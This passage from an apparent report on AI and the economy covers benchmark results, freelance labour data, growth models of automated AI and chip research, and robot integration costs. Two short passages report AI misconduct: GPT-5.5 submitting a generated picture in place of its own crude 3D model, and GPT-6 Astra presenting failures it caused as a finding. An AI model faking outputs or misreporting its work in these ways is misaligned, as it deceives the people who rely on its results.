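Computing isn't ahead, which is surprising if coding is the work that AI does best. This is partly because the computing tasks were longer. Its success rate would be about 61 percent on tasks as short as the office ones, based on the relationship between length and success that Mertens and colleagues estimate for computing. The rest of the gap is probably due to the test, which allowed only a single written answer of at most 700 words. A model that can't run its code and fix the errors loses much of its advantage in programming. The test's design also explains why management does well, since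 the prompt supplied the context that a manager would normally have to find.

Newer models improved by similar amounts in nearly every type of work. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, their success rate on most text tasks would reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030. The similar gains across types of work are consistent with general improvement, but would also appear if developers had paid for training data in every profession.

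There is less evidence about coding tools. *CEO-Bench* kept the model fixed and changed its harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Agents did worse in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex than in a simple harness, perhaps because the instructions in those coding products are meant for software engineering. So a coding agent isn't necessarily good at other jobs. But the simple harness also let models use a computer's command line, so the comparison doesn't show whether writing code helped.

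### Time horizons outside coding

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the time horizon to other fields using nine existing benchmarks. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score. For those, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as in its own software tests, where each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Under this assumption, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about 35 percent of two-hour tasks. METR then calculated which horizon would produce the published score.

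Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or through web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter, at a minute or two, but grew about as quickly. METR put computer use about two years behind the other fields. This lag matters for office work because so much of it is done in programs designed for people using a mouse.

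Computer use has improved a lot since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of this skill, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7 percent and took roughly 75 minutes. Because OSWorld 2.0 differs from the earlier test, these scores don't show how much of the two-year gap remains.

METR's assumption about task length may also be wrong for most office work. In tests by Mertens and colleagues, a tenfold increase in task length lowers a 60 percent success rate to about 53 percent. With the slope they find in METR's software data, the rate would fall to about 34 percent. Their tests may understate the effect of length, because a person might spend most of a 20-hour task gathering information that the prompt gave to the model. But if length matters less outside coding, a rise in METR's horizon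 from one day to one week is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do a lawyer's work.

### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

Two benchmarks test AI on paid work more directly, with very different results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's benchmark, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. An expert ranks the model's work against a professional's without knowing which is which.

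The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the average project took a person 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

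| Best score | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 47% | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Mid-2026 | – | 15.8% |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both count ties as successes, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the gap. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests that GDPval's instructions are detailed and the Remote Labor Index's freelance briefs are vague, but this is probably a minor factor. Brand and Burnham (2026) write in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that both benchmarks supply the information needed for the task. The Remote Labor Index team also removed incomplete projects.

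Brand and Burnham attribute the gap partly to the length of the freelance projects and partly to models' weakness with images and other media. The second explanation is better, because the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models did no worse on projects that took freelancers longer. The two benchmarks differ most in the type of work they require. GDPval mostly requires documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the Remote Labor Index favours work that people judge by eye or ear, such as 3D models, animations and music.

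The set-up also made the early freelance scores too low. At first, models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. In the latest tests they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work. They ran in Claude Code or Codex with an added tool for operating the screen, so coding agents can at least serve as a base for design work. Some of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent comes from better tools, but the models matter too. In similar set-ups, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent, although Fable had a larger budget. With only 240 projects, the top score could be off by four or five points by chance.

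These projects also show how much harder training is without an automatic check. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models' work. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the share that people accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. Training models on such a judge's verdicts would probably lead to more fake pictures.

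Neither benchmark measures how much of a job AI can do. A third, APEX-Agents, tests models on tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and requires them to search through folders full of irrelevant files. The best score in February 2026 was 30 percent, even though the tasks take experts only about two hours. Its creators deliberately made the tasks hard for models, so the score may understate how well models do ordinary legal or financial work.

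Newer GDPval results are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* rates models against each other, with no human for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points and its closest rival has 1,857, which means Claude would be expected to win about 51 percent of direct comparisons between the two. These ratings don't measure whether an employer would accept the work.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standards for employees. In October, the best two models met 65 percent of the requirements, and staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so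 22 percent of the runs failed. It then presented the failures as a finding about the models.

By then, Epoch AI had partly automated one job, making basic charts, and had dropped it from the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models, and none met the employee standard. A firm may see little benefit from a model while it still has to correct the model's work, and then hand over the whole task once corrections are no longer needed.

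### What people use AI for

Actual AI use is still concentrated in software. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by occupational task. In its first edition, from February 2025, computing and mathematical tasks made up 37 percent of conversations, although computing and mathematical occupations employ 3 to 4 percent of US workers.

The concentration in software is greater among agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools that connect AI models to other software through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Software and IT account for 67 percent of the tools, and packages made up mainly of such tools account for 90 percent of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service account for 18 percent of the tools but only about 5 percent of downloads, compared with 11 percent of use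 of Anthropic's chatbot. Downloads and conversations aren't directly comparable, but the figures suggest that workers in these fields ask AI for advice more readily than they let it act.

AI can also take over an occupation's work without anyone in that occupation using it. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) finds that people use AI for tasks outside their jobs, and that some of these tasks become routine. In an August survey of 1,106 employed Americans, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said AI now does work they used to give to a coworker or contractor. If a shop owner drafts her own lease with AI, a lawyer loses the work even if the law firm has never bought an AI product.

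### Jobs and wages outside software

Freelance markets should show the effects of automation early, because clients can stop ordering work without laying anyone off. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports a count of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects in 2025. Postings fell by 32 percent for writing, 27 percent for IT and networking, and 20 percent for translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for the whole market. Postings fell in 11 of 12 categories in 2025, so Upwork may also have had problems unrelated to AI.

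A study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, which followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026, finds a smaller effect. Demand fell by about 7 percent in the categories most exposed to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Qualifications, work history and ratings also became less useful for predicting whom clients hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem less willing to pay extra for a skilled writer when AI can improve the work of an average one.

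AI's effect on pay depends on the kind of work. Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for AI-assisted creative production rose by 90 percent in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13 percent. For professional services in which experts use AI, volume rose by 72 percent and earnings by 22 percent. Upwork has an interest in presenting freelancing as a good career, but the difference between the two categories fits Jones's example of the radiologists.

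The effects are harder to find among employees. *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (Lennox and Dixon, 2026) reviews studies that find small overall effects on jobs and pay in exposed occupations, with some losses among beginners. US companies blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026, according to figures in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is about 1 percent of all layoffs in a typical half-year, and the count doesn't separate clerks from programmers.

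Lennox and Dixon simulate AI's longer-run effects on the Australian economy, covering 97 occupations in 45 industries. They use a general-equilibrium model, in which wages, prices and investment adjust to one another. For each task, firms choose the cheapest of three options: a worker alone, a worker with AI, or a machine with AI. After roughly two decades in the simulation, workers use AI for 47 percent of the tasks people did before, and machines do 9 percent. Clerical, administrative and sales occupations lose jobs, while most manual occupations gain them. Changes in wages have little to do with how well an occupation paid at the start.

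The model's job losses are more convincing than its job gains, because it keeps total employment fixed and has no unemployment. Every job lost in an office therefore has to reappear somewhere else, however hard it is for clerks to change trades.

### A likely order

The order below is based on when AI will do most of the work in each field without needing corrections.

1. **Customer support by text, and routine clerical work.** The tasks are short and mistakes are usually cheap. AI's written answers are already among the most usable here. Translation and simple copywriting belong in this group too.
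2. **Bookkeeping and routine accounting.** Coding agents can write the programs that do much of this work, and bank records provide a partial check. An accountant will still have to decide the unusual cases.
3. **Legal drafting and engineering design.** Models may write most first drafts well before lawyers stop correcting them. Engineering is the hardest field to place, because simulations provide good checks but models are still poor at 3D design.
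4. **Management.** Feedback is slow, errors are hard to undo, and much of the relevant knowledge exists only in people's heads.

Several observations would change this order. If lawyers began accepting AI-drafted contracts without edits before accountants accepted a month's books prepared by AI, automatic checks would matter less, and general ability more, than this order implies. If models reached 50 percent on the design projects in the Remote Labor Index while their legal work still needed editing, engineering should move ahead of law. If a model ran real businesses profitably for a year, management should move up. If support departments that had switched to AI started rehiring people, the limited harm from mistakes would be a poor reason to put customer support first.

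How far other work lags behind coding could also matter more than the order in which sectors follow. If models kept improving at programming through 2027 but still met only about two thirds of the requirements in Epoch AI's office, little of their coding skill would be carrying over to other work.

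## From software to chips and science: the research route

AI could change a sector by speeding up the research that improves its technology, even if AI does none of the sector's everyday work. People who expect this usually describe a chain of effects that starts with AI automating AI research, which consists largely of writing and running programs. Better AI then does research in other fields, starting with computer chips. Better chips make it possible to run more AI, which speeds up research on medicines, materials and machines. If the whole chain works, the 1 to 6 percent that free software adds to output would be a small part of what automated coding contributes.

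### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three ways AI could help produce more or better AI. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, so the same chips run more capable models. In the chip technology loop, AI does the thinking in hardware research at companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (machines for chip factories), so the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories and mine the raw materials.

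| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | Trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and make the new chips | 65% | Millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The fastest loop is the least likely to keep accelerating. All the figures are rough, especially those in the last column. More than half of the room for software improvement, measured in orders of magnitude, depends on a guess about how much more efficiently a program could learn than a human brain.

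The odds come from estimates of how much a technology improves with more research. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses a number called r, which is how many times a technology's efficiency doubles when the total research put into it doubles. If r is 1.2 for AI software, doubling the total research makes the software 2.3 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is 0.8, the software becomes only 1.7 times as efficient, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

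For software, the estimates are close to the dividing line. Past efficiency gains imply an r of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought estimates about 1.2 after several adjustments, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For chips, r has recently been about 5, or about 3 if you count the researchers' thinking but not their equipment. The r values of different loops add up, so two loops that would each fade alone could accelerate together.

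### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put these loops into a model of the whole economy. They call growth explosive when the growth rate keeps rising, which is a stronger result than a growth effect. In their type of model, advances become harder to find as a technology improves, so steady progress requires more and more research.

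The condition for explosive growth is:

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Each f is the fraction of tasks that AI does in one part of the economy. Y is the production of goods and services, S is research on AI software, H is research on computer hardware, and A is research on all other technology. Each β measures diminishing returns to research in one field. The higher the β, the faster advances become harder to find. β is the inverse of Forethought's r, so a β of 0.2 corresponds to an r of 5. α is capital's share of income, and 1−α is labour's.

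To see where the condition comes from, suppose AI labour grows by 1 percent a year while the number of people stays the same.

1. AI does a fraction fS of the tasks in software research, so research effort there grows by fS percent a year. Dividing by βS gives the rate at which software can keep improving.
2. In the same way, hardware improves by fH/βH percent a year, and other technology by fA/βA percent.
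3. Better technology raises output, and the added output pays for investment, which raises output again. This is why the last term is divided by 1−α. AI labour in production adds a further fY percent, because the same investment effect exactly makes up for labour's limited share of income.
4. As output grows, firms buy more chips. The amount of AI labour depends on the number of chips, the quality of each chip and the efficiency of the software, so the three growth rates add up.

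The sum is the percentage growth in AI labour that 1 percent growth in AI labour makes possible. If it is 0.8, growth fades, while at 1.3 growth can get faster each year. The software and hardware terms are Forethought's first two loops, and fY covers making chips and everything else the economy produces. Automating all production and nothing else gives a sum of exactly 1, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots.

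### Why hardware research counts most

Davidson and colleagues set βS at 1, βH at 0.2 and βA at 3.1. With a labour share of about 0.6, these values give the four kinds of automation very different weights.

| What AI automates | β | Research effort needed to keep up the pace after the technology doubles | Contribution to the sum if fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software research | 1 | 2 times | 1 |
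| Hardware research | 0.2 | 1.15 times | 5 |
| Other research | 3.1 | 8.6 times | 0.54 |
| Production of goods and services | – | – | 1 |

If AI does the same fraction of tasks everywhere, the threshold is 13 percent, because the contributions add up to about 7.5 and 1 divided by 7.5 is 0.13. The threshold is 17 percent if AI works only in software and hardware research, and 20 percent if it works only in hardware research. If AI works only in software research, it just reaches the threshold when it does all of the tasks.

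These low thresholds depend heavily on βH. The middle column below uses Forethought's r of 3 for the thinking part of hardware research, and the right column assumes chips become as hard to improve as software.

| Where AI works | βH = 0.2 | βH = 0.33 | βH = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 13% | 18% | 28% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 25% | 50% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 33% | 100% |
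| Software research only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The right-hand column could become realistic as the current way of making chips approaches its limits. Forethought estimates that this method can improve about a hundredfold before further progress would need a different technology.

Even so, automating one more percentage point of hardware research probably has a larger effect than automating one more point of software research. Automating hardware research can also make up for a low r in software. If that r were only 0.5, fully automating software research would contribute 0.5 to the sum, and automating 10 percent of hardware research would supply the rest at Davidson and colleagues' value of βH. Software-first automation would therefore spread much further if AI moved into hardware research early than if it only kept improving at software.

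Davidson and colleagues also simulate how fast this could happen. They calibrate the simulation to trends in AI progress and assume that AI fully automates software research and does 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. The simulation reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. The sum in this case is about 1.33, and the 5 percent in hardware research accounts for three quarters of the excess over 1. Real output can't become infinite, so the result is best read as growth becoming extremely fast until something outside the model, such as energy, limits it.

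Full automation of software research is a demanding assumption. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's research and development, which suggests that even the leading companies are some way from full automation. The condition also leaves out delays. It determines whether growth accelerates, but a loop that has to wait years for new factories can meet it and still be slow.

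The simple sum also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1, so output can keep rising as AI improves at its own tasks, even if people do theirs no faster. If σ is below 1 and the fraction of tasks automated stays fixed, the tasks that people still do eventually limit progress. According to Davidson and colleagues, the result survives these bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Reaching the thresholds of 13 to 20 percent would then only start an explosion, and automation would have to keep spreading to sustain it.

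### AI in chip design

Chip design is the part of hardware research closest to programming. Engineers decide on a chip's architecture, write its logic in a language that resembles code, test the logic in simulation and arrange the circuits on the chip. They then send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) put the usual cost of getting to tape-out at more than $400 million, with hundreds of people working for 18 to 36 months. They work for Verkor, a company that sells AI for chip design.

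Google's AlphaChip automated one of these steps. It learns by reinforcement learning, treating layout as a game in which it places blocks of circuits on a grid one at a time. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that it produces a layout in hours, where people need weeks or months. Google had used it for three generations of its AI chips by 2024, and for four by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). The Decoder reports that AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in one generation, making the wiring 3.2 percent shorter than human experts did, and 25 blocks in the next, making it 6.2 percent shorter. Other researchers, including Igor Markov in *The False Dawn*, dispute AlphaChip's advantage, and even the reported reductions in wiring are modest.

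AI did more of the work on Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which runs trained models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, AI helped implement and test the design and improve its arithmetic circuits. AI made one type of multiplier 56 percent better than the human version and reduced the area of the matrix multiplication units by 10 percent. People remained responsible for the architecture. OpenAI says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, while Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hires. Both are fast by industry standards, but the 16-month figure is the better comparison for a project that starts from nothing.

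Newer systems turn a written request into a chip layout. In December 2025, Verkor's agent designed a simple processor from a 219-word specification in 12 hours. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) compares the processor's performance with that of a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. The agent used many tens of billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, 50 billion tokens would cost $50,000. That is a tiny fraction of the design budget for an ordinary chip, though such a chip is also far more complicated.

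By May 2026, an updated version of the agent could handle tasks 80 times larger. It spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method of compressing a language model's working memory. Google had announced the method on 24 March and Verkor published the design on 7 May, so it took about six weeks to turn a software idea into a hardware design. The testing was less thorough than a manufacturer would want. Few simulation servers were available, so the agent could check the design with a complete language model only on very short texts.

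A start-up called Architect Labs reports a similar result. Two people wrote the specification for its Redwood chip, and AI produced and checked the logic in under two weeks. So far, Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and its claimed efficiency is a projection.

| System | What AI did | What people did | How far the chip got |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | Placed blocks of circuits | Everything else | Google's data centres |
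| Jalapeño | Improved circuits, helped with implementation and testing | Architecture, overall design | Tape-out and manufacture |
| Redwood | Logic, testing, firmware | Specification | FPGA |
| Design Conductor 2.0 | Architecture, logic, testing, layout | A one-page request | FPGA layout |

Chips are further from mass production when AI has done more of the design. This may be partly because the more ambitious systems are only months old. The cost of mistakes also matters. Programmers can fix a faulty program with an update, but a faulty chip may need new masks, the stencils that print its circuits. A set for the most advanced process costs over $30 million.

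Chip design still offers AI much of the quick feedback that helped with coding. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set goals and approved the work while agents designed a small processor. The worker agents' test record lists 115 simulations, 40 FPGA implementations and only four runs on a physical board. Large chips need far more testing. Nvidia's engineers use billions of hours of computing a year to test their designs, according to Electronic Specifier's *Industry's first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* (2026), which reports on a new product from the design-software company Cadence. Automating the engineers' work would not reduce the amount of computing needed, and might increase it.

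### Designing a chip and making one

Ricursive Intelligence (2025), a company founded by two of AlphaChip's creators, aims to use AI to design the chips that train the next AI. Co-founder Anna Goldie talks of designing a chip in a week, which would make specialized chips worth designing for uses such as spacecraft or augmented reality.

Jalapeño suggests how much time that would save. If design work began in mid-2024 and tape-out came about 16 months later, OpenAI finished the design in late 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that TSMC manufactures the chip. OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Even if the design had taken a week, the first systems would have arrived about a year after the design was finished.

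The cost of masks also limits how many special chip designs are worth making. If a set of masks costs $30 million, it adds $3,000 to the price of each chip in a run of 10,000, but only $30 in a run of a million. Older processes have cheaper masks, so Goldie's special chips may be made on those processes first.

A larger problem for the chip technology loop is that design is only part of hardware research. Much of the past improvement in computing came from chipmakers learning to make smaller transistors, work that the systems above do not do. The low value of βH reflects that progress as well as better designs. If design made up a third of hardware research, AI would have to do 60 percent of design work to reach the 20 percent threshold for hardware as a whole.

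AI will probably take longer to reach the rest. Forethought's reasons are that specialists pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship, the tasks are more varied than in software, and many experiments need physical equipment. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, similarly argues that AI can repeat the whole cycle of generating and testing an idea thousands of times in software, whereas chips and drugs require physical tests. This is too strong for chip design, since simulators and FPGAs can test much of a design, but it fits new manufacturing processes much better.

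### Research's share of growth

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think the research route gets too much attention. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimate that private and public research together raised US productivity by about 0.4 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, which was half of the growth in total factor productivity. Output per hour grew by 1.9 percent a year. Research accounted for only a fifth of that growth, while investment in equipment and buildings accounted for about half. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so they expect companies to earn more from AI that does ordinary jobs than from AI that does research.

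Critics of Erdil and Barnett might reply that research has contributed little because there has been little of it, and that AI could multiply the amount. Erdil and Barnett partly accept this. They say that a technology able to automate all research, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but that using it across the economy would add more.

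Erdil and Barnett disagree with Davidson and colleagues less than it appears about research outside computing. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1 percent more labour raises output by 0.6 percent, while 1 percent more research raises it by 0.3 percent, even under assumptions favourable to research. That ratio of about two to one is close to the one in Davidson and colleagues' model, where production contributes 1 and other research contributes 0.54. So if AI did all the world's research on medicines, materials and machines but nothing else, growth would rise for a time but wouldn't become explosive. The two groups disagree mainly about software and chips, which feed back into the supply of AI.

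Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research before other work. They judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The others included preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials safely. They found the same pattern in a dozen research occupations and concluded that an AI able to do a researcher's entire job could already do most other jobs.

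This is a good argument against complete automation of science in the near future, but a weaker one against partial automation. Six tasks out of 14 is 43 percent, well above the thresholds of 13 to 20 percent. Some of the other tasks require operating software or planning long projects, and AI has improved at both since Erdil and Barnett wrote. The remaining tasks are mostly work with hands and instruments. Whether that work delays everything else again depends on σ.

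### Experiments and parallel work

AI research needs experiments, which run on scarce chips. Erdil and Barnett point out that the computing power used for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that the experiments matter. They take a rough value of σ from manufacturing, where one study estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. They argue that, with this value, a software-only acceleration would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

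Under the formula for free software in an earlier section, unlimited thinking on a fixed stock of chips would raise research effort at most about fivefold if thinking and computing each account for half the cost of AI research and σ is 0.7. Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, as Erdil and Barnett acknowledge, and a factory may be a poor comparison. Better researchers can also choose more informative experiments.

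Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the opposing case. Soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, existing chips could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers, and progress would speed up at once. Whether progress would then keep accelerating is less certain. Forethought estimates that r is between 0.5 and 2, after allowing for scarce computing. If chips do limit progress, better chips become more valuable, which is another reason the move into hardware research matters.

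Adding more researchers may also bring diminishing returns, as Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026). Two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm, whereas two bakeries make twice as much bread as one. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for others. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers work on it, because they need to test one set of changes before they choose the next.

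Trammell therefore adds to the usual models a limit on how many researchers a field can use productively at one time. Better tools raise this limit, as software for coordinating teams of AI agents already does. The outcome depends on how fast the limit rises.

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later.
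- If it rises only fast enough for steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate.

Copies of a model can share everything they learn without years of training, and Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a small group of people who disagree. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when extra agents stop helping. This would provide the missing number for AI research, although a result for software might not carry over to other fields.

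The limit is probably tightest where experiments are slow. If each round of test chips takes three months and a new manufacturing process needs ten rounds, developing it takes two and a half years. A million AI researchers could make each round more informative and might reduce the number of rounds, but they would still have to run them one after another.

### Bottlenecks within research

Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of earlier sections) calculates how much such bottlenecks could slow research as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), he models a research project as many tasks, each done by people or machines. He sets σ between the tasks at 0.5. Machines, from computers to microscopes, initially account for a third of research spending.

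If every machine became infinitely good at what it already does, research would speed up by a factor of only 2.25, because people would still do the remaining tasks at the old speed. If AI improved only half of the machine tasks, leaving equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges unchanged, the factor would be 1.44. Much larger gains are possible only if AI also takes over tasks that people do now.

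| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 20% | 3.5 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

These are upper limits because they assume infinitely productive machines of every kind. They also describe only the initial effects, which shrink as advances become harder to find.

In the 20 percent row, the result depends heavily on σ. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating just over 20 percent of hardware research makes growth explosive. In Benjamin Jones's, it makes hardware research at most 3.5 times as fast. At that maximum, chips that had doubled in performance per dollar every two years would double every seven months. That would be an enormous change for the computer industry, but it would not by itself make progress keep accelerating.

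Benjamin Jones has some evidence for his choice of σ. An earlier study he co-wrote estimated it in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a typical value of about 0.5, though it measured how researchers on a team complement one another, not how people and machines do. Like Charles Jones, he points to computers, which have sped up calculation enormously without speeding up economics as much. Benjamin Jones's estimate seems the better guide to the next few years, when people will still do most of the hands-on work in hardware research. Davidson and colleagues' result becomes more relevant if AI and robots take over that work quickly, because the limit then keeps rising.

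Faster research in a few fields would also do less for the whole economy than for those fields. Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. If batteries improved ten times as fast but building methods didn't change, the cost of a house would hardly fall. Still, modest gains in growth would compound over time. At 1.8 percent growth a year, living standards rise about 15-fold in 150 years, and at 2.6 percent they rise almost 50-fold.

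The effect should vary a lot among the sciences. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and modest gains in drug development and particle physics, where much of the work is experiments. Chip research is in between, since design is more like software and manufacturing is more like drug development. In the experimental fields, a machine that could prepare samples and run the instruments would raise the limit on progress more than better reasoning would.

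## From code to robot control

Many robots are already strong and precise enough for laboratory and factory work that people still do. But an industrial arm usually repeats a fixed sequence of movements and fails if a part arrives in an unexpected position. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* (2026). Better software could make these existing robots more useful.

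### The software in a working robot

A robot's lowest layer of software adjusts the motors many times a second, and the manufacturer normally supplies it. The motion program sits above that layer, and a simple routine is a few lines long. In RAPID, the language for robots made by the Swiss company ABB, a typical line gives the type of movement, the target position, the speed, how closely the arm must pass the target, and the tool it is carrying.

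Some robots also have perception software, which uses camera images to locate objects, and planning software, which chooses the order of actions and a path that avoids collisions. Older factory robots need little of either, because engineers fix every part in a known place.

System integration turns a purchased robot into a working production cell. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020) draws on interviews about this work with robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes in Europe. Specialist firms design the cell, often with a cage around it, and program the robot to respond to sensors and to the factory's other machines. Robot makers use different programming interfaces, so knowledge of one system is of limited use on another. Even a small change to a production line can mean calling the specialists back.

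Only part of this work is code. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) describes a project in which the integrator designed a cell and then found that a pole at the site blocked the robot's path. An AI could rewrite the motion program in minutes, but if the arm can't reach around the pole, someone has to move the robot or the pole.

### What free programming would save

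BCG, a consulting firm, estimated that a complete spot-welding robot system in the US car industry cost $133,000 in 2014. The robot and its software made up a quarter of that estimate, and systems engineering (programming, installation and integration) made up about $46,000. The rest was mostly for peripheral equipment such as sensors and safety barriers.

BCG doesn't price programming separately, so the middle column below is based on the assumption that it makes up half of the engineering cost. The last column shows the most that AI could save by doing all of the engineering for free.

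| Part of the cell | Cost in 2014 | Programming free | All engineering free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and its software | $33,000 | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| Systems engineering | $46,000 | $23,000 | $0 |
| Safety equipment, sensors and other costs | $54,000 | $54,000 | $54,000 |
| Total | $133,000 | $110,000 | $87,000 |

The cell becomes 17 percent cheaper in the first case and 35 percent cheaper in the second. The second case is unrealistic, because someone still has to bolt the robot to the floor and connect the cables.

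Engineering was already getting cheaper before AI could write much code. The same kind of system fell in price from $182,000 in 2005 to $133,000 in 2014, and systems engineering accounted for $35,000 of that drop. Simpler programming tools could continue this trend. IFR's *Advances in programming lower cost of adoption*, from the robot industry's trade association, cites an expert estimate that graphical tools can save up to 75 percent of installation time and cost. A 75 percent cut in BCG's engineering costs would make the cell 26 percent cheaper. Because the estimate is an "up to" figure from an industry body, it is probably near the top of what customers achieve.

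Other projects leave more room for savings. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* reports that integration sometimes costs four to five times as much as the hardware. In BCG's example, everything except the robot costs three times as much as the robot. These ratios can overstate the possible savings from software, because they include cages and fixtures as well as code.

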